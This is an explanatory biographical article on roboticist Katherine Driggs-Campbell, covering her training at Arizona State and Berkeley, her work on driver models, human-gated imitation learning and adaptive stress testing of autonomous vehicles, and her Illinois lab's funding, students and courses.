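# Katherine Driggs-Campbell: education, research career and the Human-Centered Autonomy Lab

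## Arizona State and Berkeley, 2008 to 2017: from chemical sensors to models of human drivers

Katherine (Katie) Driggs-Campbell is a roboticist who studies how robots and automated vehicles can work safely around people. She is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where she leads the Human-Centered Autonomy Lab. Her faculty page, *Katie Driggs-Campbell*, lists a bachelor's in electrical engineering from Arizona State University (2012) and a master's (2015) and doctorate (2017) in electrical engineering and computer sciences from the University of California, Berkeley.

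Driggs-Campbell graduated summa cum laude from Arizona State and was the year's outstanding graduating senior in electrical engineering. Her online curriculum vitae also lists scholarships from 2008 on, including the university's Provost Scholarship and one from the Society of American Military Engineers. From November 2009 she worked with NJ Tao on wearable chemical sensors for epidemiology, the study of what causes disease across a population. A wearable sensor can measure the air that its wearer breathes. In May 2011, while still an undergraduate, she gave a plenary talk on this line of work at the University of Birmingham. In 2012 she was first author of a paper on a device that measures volatile organic compounds, the vapors that fuels, paints and solvents give off. The device sent readings to a smartphone every three minutes and could resolve differences of four parts per billion.

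That summer she interned at TASER International, which makes electroshock weapons, and worked on control mechanisms meant to widen the weapon's safety margin while keeping its power to incapacitate. These early projects have little clear connection to her later career. The TASER work was a control problem involving a person, but the chemical sensor work was instrumentation, and she stopped working on it after leaving Arizona, apart from one more co-authored paper in 2013.

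In August 2012 Driggs-Campbell began graduate research at Berkeley under Ruzena Bajcsy. Bajcsy had earned her doctorate at Stanford under the artificial-intelligence pioneer John McCarthy and founded a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania before moving to Berkeley. Much of Bajcsy's work concerns active perception, in which a machine moves or refocuses its sensors to get the information it needs. Driggs-Campbell applied active perception to surveillance in the summer of 2015, as an intern at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center.

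Her department gave her a fellowship in 2013 and its Chair's Special Award in both 2013 and 2014. She was co-president of the electrical engineering graduate students' association and then of Berkeley's organization for women in computer science and electrical engineering. Her main concerns in those posts were impostor syndrome and diversity, according to a biography accompanying her 2017 research abstract, *Towards Trustworthy Autonomy*. She received the Demetri Angelakos Memorial Achievement Award in 2016 for this community work.

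### Why a car has to predict people

Some terms recur throughout her research. An autonomous system is a machine, such as a robot or a driverless car, that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it senses. In a human-in-the-loop system, such as a car that can brake or steer for its driver, a person and an automatic controller both affect what happens. Validation means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

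At Berkeley, Driggs-Campbell argued that automated cars need a driver model, a mathematical description that predicts what a human driver will do next. A car needs this model both when it shares control with its driver and when it drives itself among human drivers. Shared control was likely to last for years, because carmakers would add automation one level at a time.

People are hard to represent in such models. In the talk abstract *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Driggs-Campbell (2019) wrote that they "tend to defy expected behaviors". They also break many standard assumptions of robotics. One is the Markov property, which holds that what happens next depends only on the present state. A driver who has spent ten minutes stuck behind a truck may behave differently from one who has just caught up with it, even if both cars are in the same position and moving at the same speed.

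A safety system can do without a driver model at low speed. In *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017), Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues took inspiration from Volvo's City Safety system, which works below 35 miles per hour. City Safety computes everywhere the car could be during the next half second and checks whether a detected object lies in that region. At 35 miles per hour a car covers about eight meters in that time, so the region is small. At highway speed the region grows so large that the system would interfere constantly, so an engineer has to predict where the driver is *likely* to go.

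### The simulator

Answering that requires recordings of people driving, including people driving badly. Researchers can't tell subjects to text on a real road, so the Berkeley group had collected data with a computer simulation, which subjects complained was unrealistic. *Experimental Design for Human-in-the-Loop Driving Simulations* (Driggs-Campbell, Bellegarda and colleagues, 2014) described its replacement. Driggs-Campbell's 2015 master's thesis has the same title.

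The driver faces three angled screens in a cockpit that pitches, rolls, turns and moves up and down to reproduce the forces of driving. Commercial software simulates the road, the traffic and the car. It receives the driver's steering and pedal inputs and sends the car's motion back to the cockpit 200 times a second. The group tuned most of the forces by hand from drivers' feedback, and set the pedals so that the car takes twelve seconds to reach 60 miles per hour and four to stop from that speed.

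Much of the equipment for watching the driver was homemade. Conductive paint turned the steering wheel into four touch sensors, which showed whether the driver's hands were on it. A phone app rang at random intervals of 30 to 60 seconds with a question to answer, and logged when the driver picked up the phone, touched the screen and put the phone down, so a researcher could match the car's path to the exact moments of distraction. The simulated radar and lane sensors imitated hardware that a real car could carry, except that the radar detected every object in the scene at every time step. Real radar misses some objects, so a model built on these data would lose that advantage on the road.

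The simulator's safety protocol included a fence and two emergency switches. To spare subjects distress, it also limited obstacles to animals, vehicles and inanimate objects, so the simulator could not produce data on how drivers react to a pedestrian in their way.

### Three parts of a doctoral thesis

Driggs-Campbell finished her doctorate in May 2017, shortly before leaving for a postdoctoral position at Stanford. Her thesis, *Tools for Trustworthy Autonomy*, uses evidence from user studies in a motion simulator and covers prediction, control and the interface between driver and machine.

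The prediction part develops the empirical reachable set, the driver model described below. The control part uses such predictions in a scheme for taking over from a driver as seldom as possible, and in planning maneuvers in which an automated car and a human driver respond to each other. Control is "intuitive" here when an automated car moves much as a human-driven car does, which gives other drivers the cues they already use. People often guess from the way a car moves that it is about to change lanes, before any turn signal.

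The interface part of the thesis treats the exchange between driver and automation as a flow of information, which information theory can measure. Performance followed a strongly concave curve as the amount of information varied, meaning that each extra unit helped less than the one before. Such a curve can peak and then fall, so a designer can search for the best amount of information to show. The thesis reports that its methods improved interaction, predictability and trustworthiness in the simulator. The trust result is probably the least certain to carry over to real roads, because drivers in a simulator don't risk a crash.

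### The empirical reachable set

The forward reachable set, a standard safety tool in control engineering, contains every state that a system could enter within a given time, whatever inputs and disturbances it meets. If the set contains no collisions, the system is provably safe, provided that the model and the bounds on the disturbances are right. When a person is driving, the set becomes enormous, because the driver could in principle turn the wheel sharply at any moment. Predicting a single exact path would be much more informative, but the prediction would almost never be right.

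The empirical reachable set falls between them. It is a region, estimated from recorded behavior, that should contain a chosen share of a person's likely future paths. An earlier version, in *Improved driver modeling for human-in-the-loop vehicular control* (Driggs-Campbell, Shia and Bajcsy, 2015), drew the boundary around every recorded path, so one erratic driver could enlarge the region. The later method discards unusual paths before drawing the boundary.

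The method starts from $N$ recorded paths, all shifted to begin at the same point. Each path belongs to a mode, such as keeping to a lane or changing lanes, and a separate classifier uses the sensor readings to identify the current mode. The method draws one band around the paths of each mode because, if half the drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a single band around all the paths would also cover the obstacle.

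For each mode, the method then looks for the smallest region $\Delta$ that contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the paths:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lambda(\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{x_i\in\Delta\}\ \ge\ \alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th recorded path, $\lambda(\Delta)$ is the size of the region, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the path stays inside the region at every time step and 0 otherwise.

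To make this computable, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues describe the region by an upper boundary $\overline{x}$ and a lower boundary $\underline{x}$, and give each path a switch $b_i$ that is 1 if the path stays in the set and 0 if it goes. At least $\alpha N$ switches must be on. (The preprint prints $N(1-\alpha)$ at this point, which contradicts its own definition of $\alpha$.) The upper boundary then has to satisfy

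$$\overline{x}-x_i\ \ge\ (1-b_i)(x_{\min}-x_i)$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the lowest position in the data at each time step. With $b_i=1$ the right-hand side vanishes, and the boundary must lie on or above path $i$. With $b_i=0$ the condition shrinks to $\overline{x}\ge x_{\min}$, which costs nothing. A mirror-image condition holds for the lower boundary. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a familiar kind of problem with yes-or-no variables that standard solvers can handle.

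In an invented example, a researcher has 100 recorded lane changes and wants the smallest region that contains 95 of them. A band around all 100 covers 60 square meters. Three drivers swung far past the middle of the new lane, and two started across and then drifted back. Dropping the five paths that swing widest reduces the band to 50 square meters, but dropping the three wide swings and the two that drifted back reduces it to 42. No other choice of five gives a smaller band, so the 42-square-meter band is the empirical reachable set for $\alpha=0.95$.

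Checking every combination of paths to reject is slow. In a timing test with 100 paths, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues needed 311 seconds to find the best four to reject this way, while their program took 0.04 seconds. The program took 0.05 seconds to choose five, for which there are about 75 million possible combinations.

A car could use the finished region much as City Safety uses its half-second one. It would identify the driver's mode, lay the matching region over the road ahead and intervene only if there was an obstacle inside. A larger $\alpha$ causes more needless interventions, while a smaller one misses more dangerous paths. The 2017 preprint did not test this use of the region, but cites a semi-autonomous controller that Shia, Gao, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues published in 2014.

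### How well it predicted

The preprint tested prediction. Ten people produced 1,000 sample lane changes on a straight, one-way, two-lane simulated road, driving at 15 to 20 meters per second (roughly 34 to 45 miles per hour). One to three other cars shared the road, and in some scenarios the car in front slowed down, forcing the driver to brake or move over. The drivers' turn signals marked where lane keeping ended and lane changing began. The signals captured the decision to change lanes, usually before the car had left its lane.

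Two scores on a validation set summarize the result. Accuracy is the share of paths that stayed inside the predicted region. Precision measures how much smaller that region is than a generic one computed from the car's current speed, where 0 means no smaller and 1 means the region has shrunk to nothing.

| Share of recorded paths kept (α) | Lane keeping: accuracy | Lane keeping: precision | Lane changing: accuracy | Lane changing: precision |
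|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The phrase "high accuracy" in the preprint's abstract is fair for lane keeping when the region is built to hold every recorded path. But a region built to hold 90% of the recorded paths ($\alpha = 0.90$) held only 72% of the validation paths in lane keeping and 68% in lane changing, so $\alpha$ greatly overstated the share of new paths that would stay inside. This is probably partly because the optimization finds the smallest possible region, whose boundary runs exactly along the outermost paths it keeps. That leaves no margin, and a new path counts as a miss if it crosses the boundary even once. A wrong prediction of the driver's mode also counts as a miss. The lane-keeping misses were small, with a cumulative distance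 outside the region of 0.17 meters at this setting, compared with 1.49 meters for lane changing.

Rejecting outliers did help where it was most needed. With all the lane changes kept, the region was only 11% smaller than the generic one, and so nearly useless, because a few strange lane changes took up much of the space. Dropping a tenth of the lane changes made the region 43% smaller but lowered accuracy by 16 points.

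Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that addresses the gap between the nominal share and the real one by sizing a region according to its errors on data held back from the fitting. Driggs-Campbell and Roy Dong, her co-author on the 2017 preprint, worked with Huang, Ji and others on a 2025 paper, listed in the dblp bibliography, that applies the technique to robots moving through crowds.

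Even with better calibration, the choice of which paths to discard would remain a problem. The method minimizes area, so it rejects extreme steering first, as Driggs-Campbell and colleagues acknowledge. This is a drawback in a safety system, because sudden swerves are rare but the most important to predict. The researchers also report that the method favors paths that slow down, and that most of its errors were in those paths.

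The more fundamental limit is that a region covering 95 of 100 past lane changes guarantees nothing about a driver who does something unlike all 100. The empirical reachable set is small enough to act on, but it lacks the proof that comes with a classical set when its assumed bounds are true. The data came from ten people on a straight simulated road and included no one driving on ice or falling asleep, so the model has no basis for predicting where a driver would go in either case.

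## Stanford, 2017 to 2018: learning from human interventions and searching for failures

In June 2017 Driggs-Campbell joined the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory as a postdoctoral scholar. Her adviser was the lab's director, Mykel Kochenderfer, whom Stanford HAI's profile *Mykel Kochenderfer* lists as an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics. According to her curriculum vitae, she led an industry-sponsored project on autonomous systems that can perceive and interact in complex urban environments. A biography from her first months there, Stanford University's *Katherine Driggs-Campbell*, adds that the systems should adapt to "new, rare encounters". Neither source names the sponsor, but it was probably the carmaker SAIC Motor, whose innovation center funded two of the main papers from these years and provided the test car for one.

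The post ended in December 2018. That month she began consulting for the Samsung Strategy and Innovation Center, where she advised the autonomous driving team on models of human behavior and on machine learning until June 2019. She had given a talk there in November on the state of the art in driver modeling.

She had mainly tried to predict the behavior of human drivers at Berkeley. At Stanford, she and her colleagues also worked on driving policies that learn from human drivers, and on ways to find a policy's failures in simulation. A research summary on the Human-Centered Autonomy Lab website, written around the end of this period, also mentions "people as sensors", a project she later continued at Illinois.

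### Why copying a driver goes wrong

Imitation learning trains a policy from examples of an expert's actions. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, engineers record an expert driving and fit a policy that reproduces the expert's action in each recorded situation. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings show almost no recoveries from the edge of the road. The policy's first small error takes the car slightly off the expert's path. The recordings include fewer examples from there, so the policy makes a larger error and the car drifts further.

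Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound this effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits, and each step has a cost of at most 1, the policy's total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

In a hypothetical example, a policy errs once in 1,000 steps, and a drive lasts 100 steps. If the policy recovers from each error at once, it makes an average of 0.1 errors per drive. If the first error leads to situations in which it errs at every remaining step, it makes an average of about 5. In the second case, doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the number of errors.

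The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as a loop:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns from the recording.
2. The learner drives. Optionally, a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether the car obeys the learner or the expert.
3. The expert labels each situation that came up with the action the expert would take there.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, a new policy learns from the whole set, and the loop returns to step 2.

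With enough rounds, some policy in the sequence has an extra cost of at most about $uT\epsilon_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is an error rate in the situations that came up during training and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. On a wide, empty road $u$ is small, but next to a cliff one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, and the guarantee may be no better than the one for behavioral cloning.

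Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off the track. Behavioral cloning didn't improve with more data because the expert's laps were so similar.

Falling off is harmless in a game, but in a real car, step 2 can put a half-trained policy in charge, and step 3 asks a person to steer a car that may not respond. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) explain why this is a bad way to collect labels. People steer by watching what the car does and correcting it. If the car never obeys them, they get no feedback. If it obeys them some of the time and the learner the rest, the steering seems to lag, and people tend to overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when trying to steady an aircraft. The labels then no longer show how the person normally drives.

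### Handing over control by rule

The group's first attempts to make DAgger safer used an automatic rule. *DropoutDAgger* (September 2017), by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, used the spread of a neural network's possible answers to judge whether the learner should act. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), by the same three researchers, got this spread from an ensemble of several networks trained for the same task. The networks tend to agree in situations that resemble their training data and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty, which the researchers call doubt.

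At every step the learner may act only if it meets both of these conditions:

$$\|\bar a_{\text{learner}}-a_{\text{expert}}\|^2\le\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{learner}}\le\chi$$

The left-hand condition limits the discrepancy between the ensemble's average action $\bar a_{\text{learner}}$ and the expert's action. The right-hand condition limits the doubt, which is the variance of the networks' proposed actions. If either condition fails, the car takes the expert's action.

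Suppose five networks output steering angles of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 degrees, and the expert would steer 5 degrees. The average output is 4 degrees, so the discrepancy is $(4-5)^2=1$, which is within its limit of $\tau=4$. The variance is $(4+1+1+0+16)/5=4.4$, which exceeds its limit of $\chi=2$, so the car follows the expert and steers 5 degrees. If the outputs were 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 degrees, the average would still be 4 but the variance would be only 0.4, and the learner would steer.

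The doubt condition is useful even when the expert's action is available for comparison, because a learner can agree with the expert by chance. Menda and colleagues tested each condition alone in a simulation of balancing a pendulum, with both set to let the learner act in the same share of situations. The doubt condition let the learner act in situations close to the training data, while the discrepancy condition let it act in scattered situations, many of them dangerous, where it happened to agree with the expert. On a simulated running robot, the doubt condition also led to better learning for the same loss in the joint performance of learner and expert. Using both conditions made the joint system safer still, but it helped the learner itself only slightly, and only at some settings.

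The method treats familiar situations as safe, which fails when the expert must regularly pass close to danger, for example through a narrow gap. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this and offer no way to choose $\tau$ and $\chi$.

The experts in both simulations were computer programs, which can supply an action at every step without tiring. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, describes the automatic switch as an advantage because it avoids the delay of a human decision. With a human expert, though, the discrepancy condition has the same problem as DAgger, because the person has to keep steering a car that follows their steering only some of the time.

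### Letting the driver decide

HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, leaves the switch to the person. The learner drives until the human supervisor judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The supervisor then takes over, steers back to safety with full control of the car, and returns control to the learner. This takeover is an intervention. In symbols, the combined policy in training round $i$ is

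$$\pi_i(x_t)=g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t)+\bigl(1-g(x_t)\bigr)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t)$$

where $g$ is 1 while the human policy $\pi_H$ is in control and 0 while the learner $\pi_{N_i}$ is. The human responds to the full situation $x_t$, the learner only to its own observation $o_t$ of it. Only the stretches with $g=1$ become new training labels. They show a person recovering from the learner's own mistakes, which is the material that behavioral cloning lacks.

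The interventions also help in choosing a threshold. Each time the supervisor takes over, the system logs the ensemble's doubt. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these entries, because the later policies are closest to the finished one. Situations with doubt above the threshold count as risky.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a one-way, two-lane road with stationary cars placed in random lanes about every 30 meters. The policy had to weave between them. It received the car's position, heading and speed, the distances to the lane edges and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane, and returned a steering angle and a speed. Behavioral cloning on 10,000 human labels produced a starting policy. HG-DAgger, DAgger and further behavioral cloning then each refined that policy over five rounds of 2,000 labels, but HG-DAgger used fewer in its last round because the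 learner needed less help by then.

In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods, measured by collisions and road departures on eight obstacle layouts. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the coin toss put the learner in control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering lag was degrading the human's labels by then, but they did not test this separately.

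The doubt threshold separated safe from risky situations well. The researchers tested the finished policy from difficult starting positions, with obstacles less than eight meters ahead in both lanes. From positions below the threshold, it had about 0.6 collisions per kilometer, compared with 7.5 from positions above it. Road departures were also more frequent above the threshold, at 12 per kilometer compared with 0.6. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the policy. They left for future work the step that would matter most for safety, handing control to a more cautious controller when doubt gets too high.

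The real-vehicle test used an MG-GS from SAIC on a test area with simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat ready in the car, while another person, who could see the simulated road, gave commands through a second steering wheel and pedals. Turning that wheel took control from the learner, and pressing a button gave it back. The finished policies drove five fixed obstacle layouts:

| Training method | Collisions | Road departures | Difference from human steering |
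|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The last column compares the overall spread of steering angles with the human's, and lower values are closer. HG-DAgger did best on every measure, but judging by the counts and per-meter rates, behavioral cloning and DAgger were each tested over only about a kilometer of driving. A difference of one collision over that distance could easily be chance, and Kelly and colleagues present the result only as a reason for more testing on real cars. They also don't compare different supervisors. A nervous driver would take over at different moments than a relaxed one, which would change the training data and the threshold.

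### When the supervisor is late

HG-DAgger depends on an expert who notices danger quickly, and a footnote in the paper excludes cases where the expert cannot. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) argue in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that delays are common even where quick reactions are possible, because supervisors get distracted or wait to see whether the policy will recover. If a supervisor grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the learner sees how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road.

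They tested this on a simulated humanoid robot, with a computer program as the expert. HG-DAgger received the same amount of data for each length of delay. Its score for early terminations, where lower is better, was 2.14 with short delays, 4.33 with medium ones and 6.69 with long ones.

Late interventions probably distort HG-DAgger's risk threshold too. If doubt rises as the car gets into trouble, the doubt recorded at a late takeover is higher, and the method then treats a larger number of risky situations as safe. Averaging doubt over only the last quarter of the interventions could make this worse, because supervisors may have come to trust the policy by then and take over later.

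Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to ask the supervisor afterwards how late each intervention was, on a four-point scale. Their method uses the answers to estimate which earlier actions led to the trouble. On a simulated highway with human supervisors, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. At a simulated intersection, the rates were much closer, at 40% and 45% respectively. None of these tests used a physical robot.

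*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence uses human-gated interventions to train a much larger system, a general-purpose robot model that takes camera images and language commands. HG-DAgger adds to its training data only while the human is in control. The newer method also learns from the stretches when the robot is in control, through reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error according to a reward. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Because the method combines human corrections with the robot's own experience, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the corrections.

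Work on automatic switching has also continued with *AutoIntervene* (2026), which transfers control in both directions between a policy and a human operator. In tests on nine real-world tasks, it improved policies with much less operator time than collecting more full demonstrations would have taken.

### Searching for likely failures

Engineers need to find out where a driving policy fails, however it was trained. Road tests are slow and expensive, and most randomly simulated drives are uneventful. In adaptive stress testing, the driving policy stays fixed while a search algorithm controls conditions such as pedestrian movements and sensor errors, and learns to cause the most probable collision it can find. Kochenderfer and others first used the method on aircraft collision avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by Koren, Alsaif, Lee and Kochenderfer,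 applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, built on that crosswalk. The paper appeared after Driggs-Campbell had moved to Illinois, where Peter Du was her doctoral student, and Kochenderfer was also an author. It describes the search as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice that assumes the Markov property. The reward for the search algorithm is

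$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if a failure occurs}\\ -10{,}000-1{,}000\,D & \text{if time runs out without one}\\ -M & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

where $D$ is the final distance in meters between car and pedestrian, and $M$ measures how unusual the algorithm's latest action was. A run that ends two meters from the pedestrian costs 12,000, and one that ends a meter away costs 11,000, so the search moves toward near misses and then collisions. If one collision needs a pedestrian to sprint and swerve, for a total $M$ of 40, and another needs only a slight hesitation and a small sensor error, for a total of 12, the search prefers the second. (The 40 and 12 are invented.)

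This reward is a problem because the most probable collision is often one the car could not have avoided. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the original search returned 25 failures, but an engineer could learn little about the driving policy from them because all 25 were versions of the same event, in which the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to it.

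Corso and colleagues tried two changes. One added a reward for failures whose paths differ from those already found. With the same number of search steps, the 25 failures now included four in which the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed too closely. Pedestrians still caused the other 15.

The other change used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that define a proper response to a dangerous situation. A collision now counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the time. The researchers tested this separately, with one car and one pedestrian. The original search mostly found collisions in which the car was not at fault. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example,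 sensor noise caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it. This makes the results more useful, but the search now leaves out collisions in which the car followed the rules, even if a careful human driver would have avoided them.

The car in these tests followed a simple formula for keeping a safe distance, so the failures are not evidence about any commercial system. The search could vary only the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed, so it could not reveal that a car fails to recognize someone in a wheelchair or brakes too late on ice. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the method as finding failures "without reducing scenario complexity", and engineers can add road friction or the paths of other cars to the search, but someone has to think of each addition and build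 it into the simulator first. The results also reveal little about how often a car would crash, because the search deliberately targets failures and their probability is calculated from an assumed model of pedestrians and sensors.

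## Illinois since 2019: the lab, its students, honors and tenure

Driggs-Campbell joined the Illinois faculty as an assistant professor in January 2019. Between February and April 2018, she had given talks at five engineering departments, including the one at Illinois, probably while looking for a faculty job. At Illinois she also belongs to the Coordinated Science Laboratory, which brings together research groups from several departments, and is an affiliate of the computing school.

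She has led a research group since her appointment. It was called the Human-Centered Autonomy Lab (HCA Lab) by May 2020, when HCA Lab's *News* reported that it had joined a new manufacturing research center. A department news article by Wyllie (2023), *Driggs-Campbell receives Early Academic Career Award in Robotics and Automation*, lists four areas of work: agricultural robotics, autonomous vehicles, crowd navigation and collaborative manufacturing. Driggs-Campbell told Wyllie that the lab starts from a hard problem or a useful application and then works out which basic tools it needs. Factories and farms were new subjects for her, since most of her research at Berkeley and Stanford had been about cars. Most of the lab's money also came from these two areas.

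### Funding

Driggs-Campbell's curriculum vitae, last updated in late 2025, lists ten sponsored projects. She led five of them, mostly as principal investigator.

| Subject | Sponsor | Project total | Years | Her role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots that work with people | Foxconn Interconnect Technology | $3,471,472 | 2020–2023 | Principal investigator, with two co-investigators |
| More independent farm robots | US Department of Agriculture | $1,047,874 | 2020–2024 | Principal investigator, with four co-investigators |
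| Flexible manufacturing | Zhejiang University's joint institute with Illinois | $900,000 | 2020–2023 | Lead, with a co-lead and five members |
| Predicting people's paths and moving through crowds | National Science Foundation (NSF) | $500,236 | 2022–2026 | Sole investigator |
| Communication between drivers and intelligent vehicles | State Farm | $108,000 | 2020–2022 | Sole investigator |

These are totals for whole projects, and the curriculum vitae does not divide them among the investigators. With a later $100,000 supplement to the NSF grant, they add up to about $6.1 million. The two projects she ran without co-investigators account for only about $0.7 million of that, so the total reflects the size of the teams she has led more than her own lab's budget.

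The Foxconn project was part of the Center for Networked Intelligent Components and Environments, which the lab joined in May 2020. The university and Foxconn Interconnect Technology, which makes connectors and cables for electronics, announced it as a $100 million center. Driggs-Campbell's project with Tim Bretl and Nancy Amato was a small part of the center.

In August 2020 the lab announced the joint center with Zhejiang University, which Driggs-Campbell led with Placid Ferreira. Its purpose was to help manufacturers respond faster to changes in what consumers want. The agriculture grant followed in December. It was meant to make field robots more independent and easier to work with, and to produce software for programming fleets of them. The co-investigators included Roy Dong, who had worked with Driggs-Campbell on the empirical reachable set at Berkeley, and Girish Chowdhary, an Illinois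 computer scientist who founded the farm robotics startup EarthSense. By 2023 the lab and EarthSense were running robots in fields and collecting data, according to Wyllie.

The NSF grant is a CAREER award, which the foundation gives to untenured faculty. A supplement to the grant extended the work to robots that move among people in warehouses.

Manufacturing accounts for about 70% of the $6.1 million, and driving for less than 2%. The lab continued to publish on driving, but in 2020 it had far more money for factory robots than for cars.

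Other researchers led the remaining five projects. The first was a $20,000 sub-award under Kochenderfer for 2019 and 2020. Driggs-Campbell leads the autonomous farming group of a national AI institute for agriculture, which provided $59,000 per member over five years. Only two of the ten projects run past 2026, both among these five. One is a center on technology for people aging with long-term disabilities, and the other is developing flying robots that can also move along a roof to inspect it.

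### Students and postdocs

Nine of her doctoral students finished between 2023 and 2025:

| Student | Year | Thesis subject | First job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Du | 2023 | Validating autonomous systems and analyzing their behavior | Nvidia |
| Shuijing Liu | 2024 | Robot navigation among people, using models of their behavior | Postdoc, University of Texas at Austin |
| Peixin Chang | 2024 | Voice-controlled robots that improve themselves | TikTok |
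| Tianchen Ji | 2024 | Robust control, anomaly detection and help for failing robots | Meta |
| Zhe Huang | 2024 | Connecting prediction and planning in human-robot interaction | Meta |
| Pulkit Katdare | 2024 | Using simulators to evaluate and train robot policies | Vayu Robotics |
| Aamir Hasan | 2024 | Personalized communication in systems that assist people | Meta |
| Jacob Wagner | 2025 | Autonomous earthmoving | CERL, a US Army construction research laboratory |
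| Haonan Chen | 2025 | Learning structured models for adaptable, general-purpose robots | Postdoc, Harvard |

Du's thesis continued the work on adaptive stress testing that had linked the new lab to Stanford. HCA Lab's *People*, an early roster, already includes all nine graduates, so they were close to a single founding generation. This helps explain why six theses came in 2024, a lot for one adviser. Liu had arrived first. Her curriculum vitae dates her doctoral study at Illinois from 2018.

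Six of the nine went to companies and two to postdoctoral posts. Wagner's first job, at the Army laboratory, matched the thesis topic most closely. The job list doesn't show how many of the others still work on robots that operate around people, since Meta, TikTok and Nvidia employ machine learning researchers for many other purposes.

Three more students had passed their preliminary examinations by late 2025. Ye-Ji Mun, who studies how robots can reduce their uncertainty about people and influence what people do, expected to finish in 2026. Neeloy Chakraborty, who works on human-robot teams that can recognize anomalies, also expected to finish in 2026 and had already written an undergraduate thesis (2021) and a master's thesis (2023) in the lab. Andre Schreiber expected to finish in 2027 with a thesis on how people can help field robots see and navigate. His 2023 master's thesis covered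 part of that problem, estimating which ground a robot can safely cross. An undated roster on HCA Lab's current website lists five other doctoral students, whose subjects include touch feedback, remote control of robots and predicting human motion.

All three former postdocs took faculty positions. Junyi Geng (2020–2021) became an assistant professor at Penn State, and Tan Chen (2021–2022) at Michigan Tech. Driggs-Campbell advised both jointly with Bretl and Amato, her partners on the Foxconn project, which probably helped fund their positions. D. Livingston McPherson (2022–2023) stayed at Illinois as an assistant teaching professor.

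### Teaching

In 2019 Driggs-Campbell and Sayan Mitra, a colleague at Illinois, introduced a course called Principles of Safe Autonomy. It covers the development of a full autonomy stack, the chain of programs that turns a vehicle's sensor readings into steering and braking. The stack can then run on a test vehicle from AutonomouStuff, a company that equips cars for research on automated driving. When HCA Lab described the vehicle in June 2020, it was a Polaris Gem e2, a small electric two-seater, and the lab was using it for research as well as teaching.

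The course emphasizes safety analysis, and a full stack is a good subject for that because errors pass from one program to the next. If the program that finds the lane places it half a meter too far left, a perfect steering program will drive the car half a meter off course, and an engineer who tests only the steering program won't find the error.

Mitra and Driggs-Campbell have also studied how to teach the mathematics of safety, publishing a paper with Katherine Braught and Yangge Li in 2025. The paper, whose title begins "Too Theoretical and Nowhere Near Interesting", is about using a software tool to motivate students in formal methods, the techniques for proving that a system meets its specification.

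Driggs-Campbell also directs the department's Introduction to Robotics course. She reworked it to cover state estimation (working out where a robot is and how it is moving), the geometry of robot arms, decision-making and motion planning, with lab sessions on a small industrial arm. She has co-taught it at Illinois's joint institute with Zhejiang University. Since 2020 she has taught a new course on human-robot interaction.

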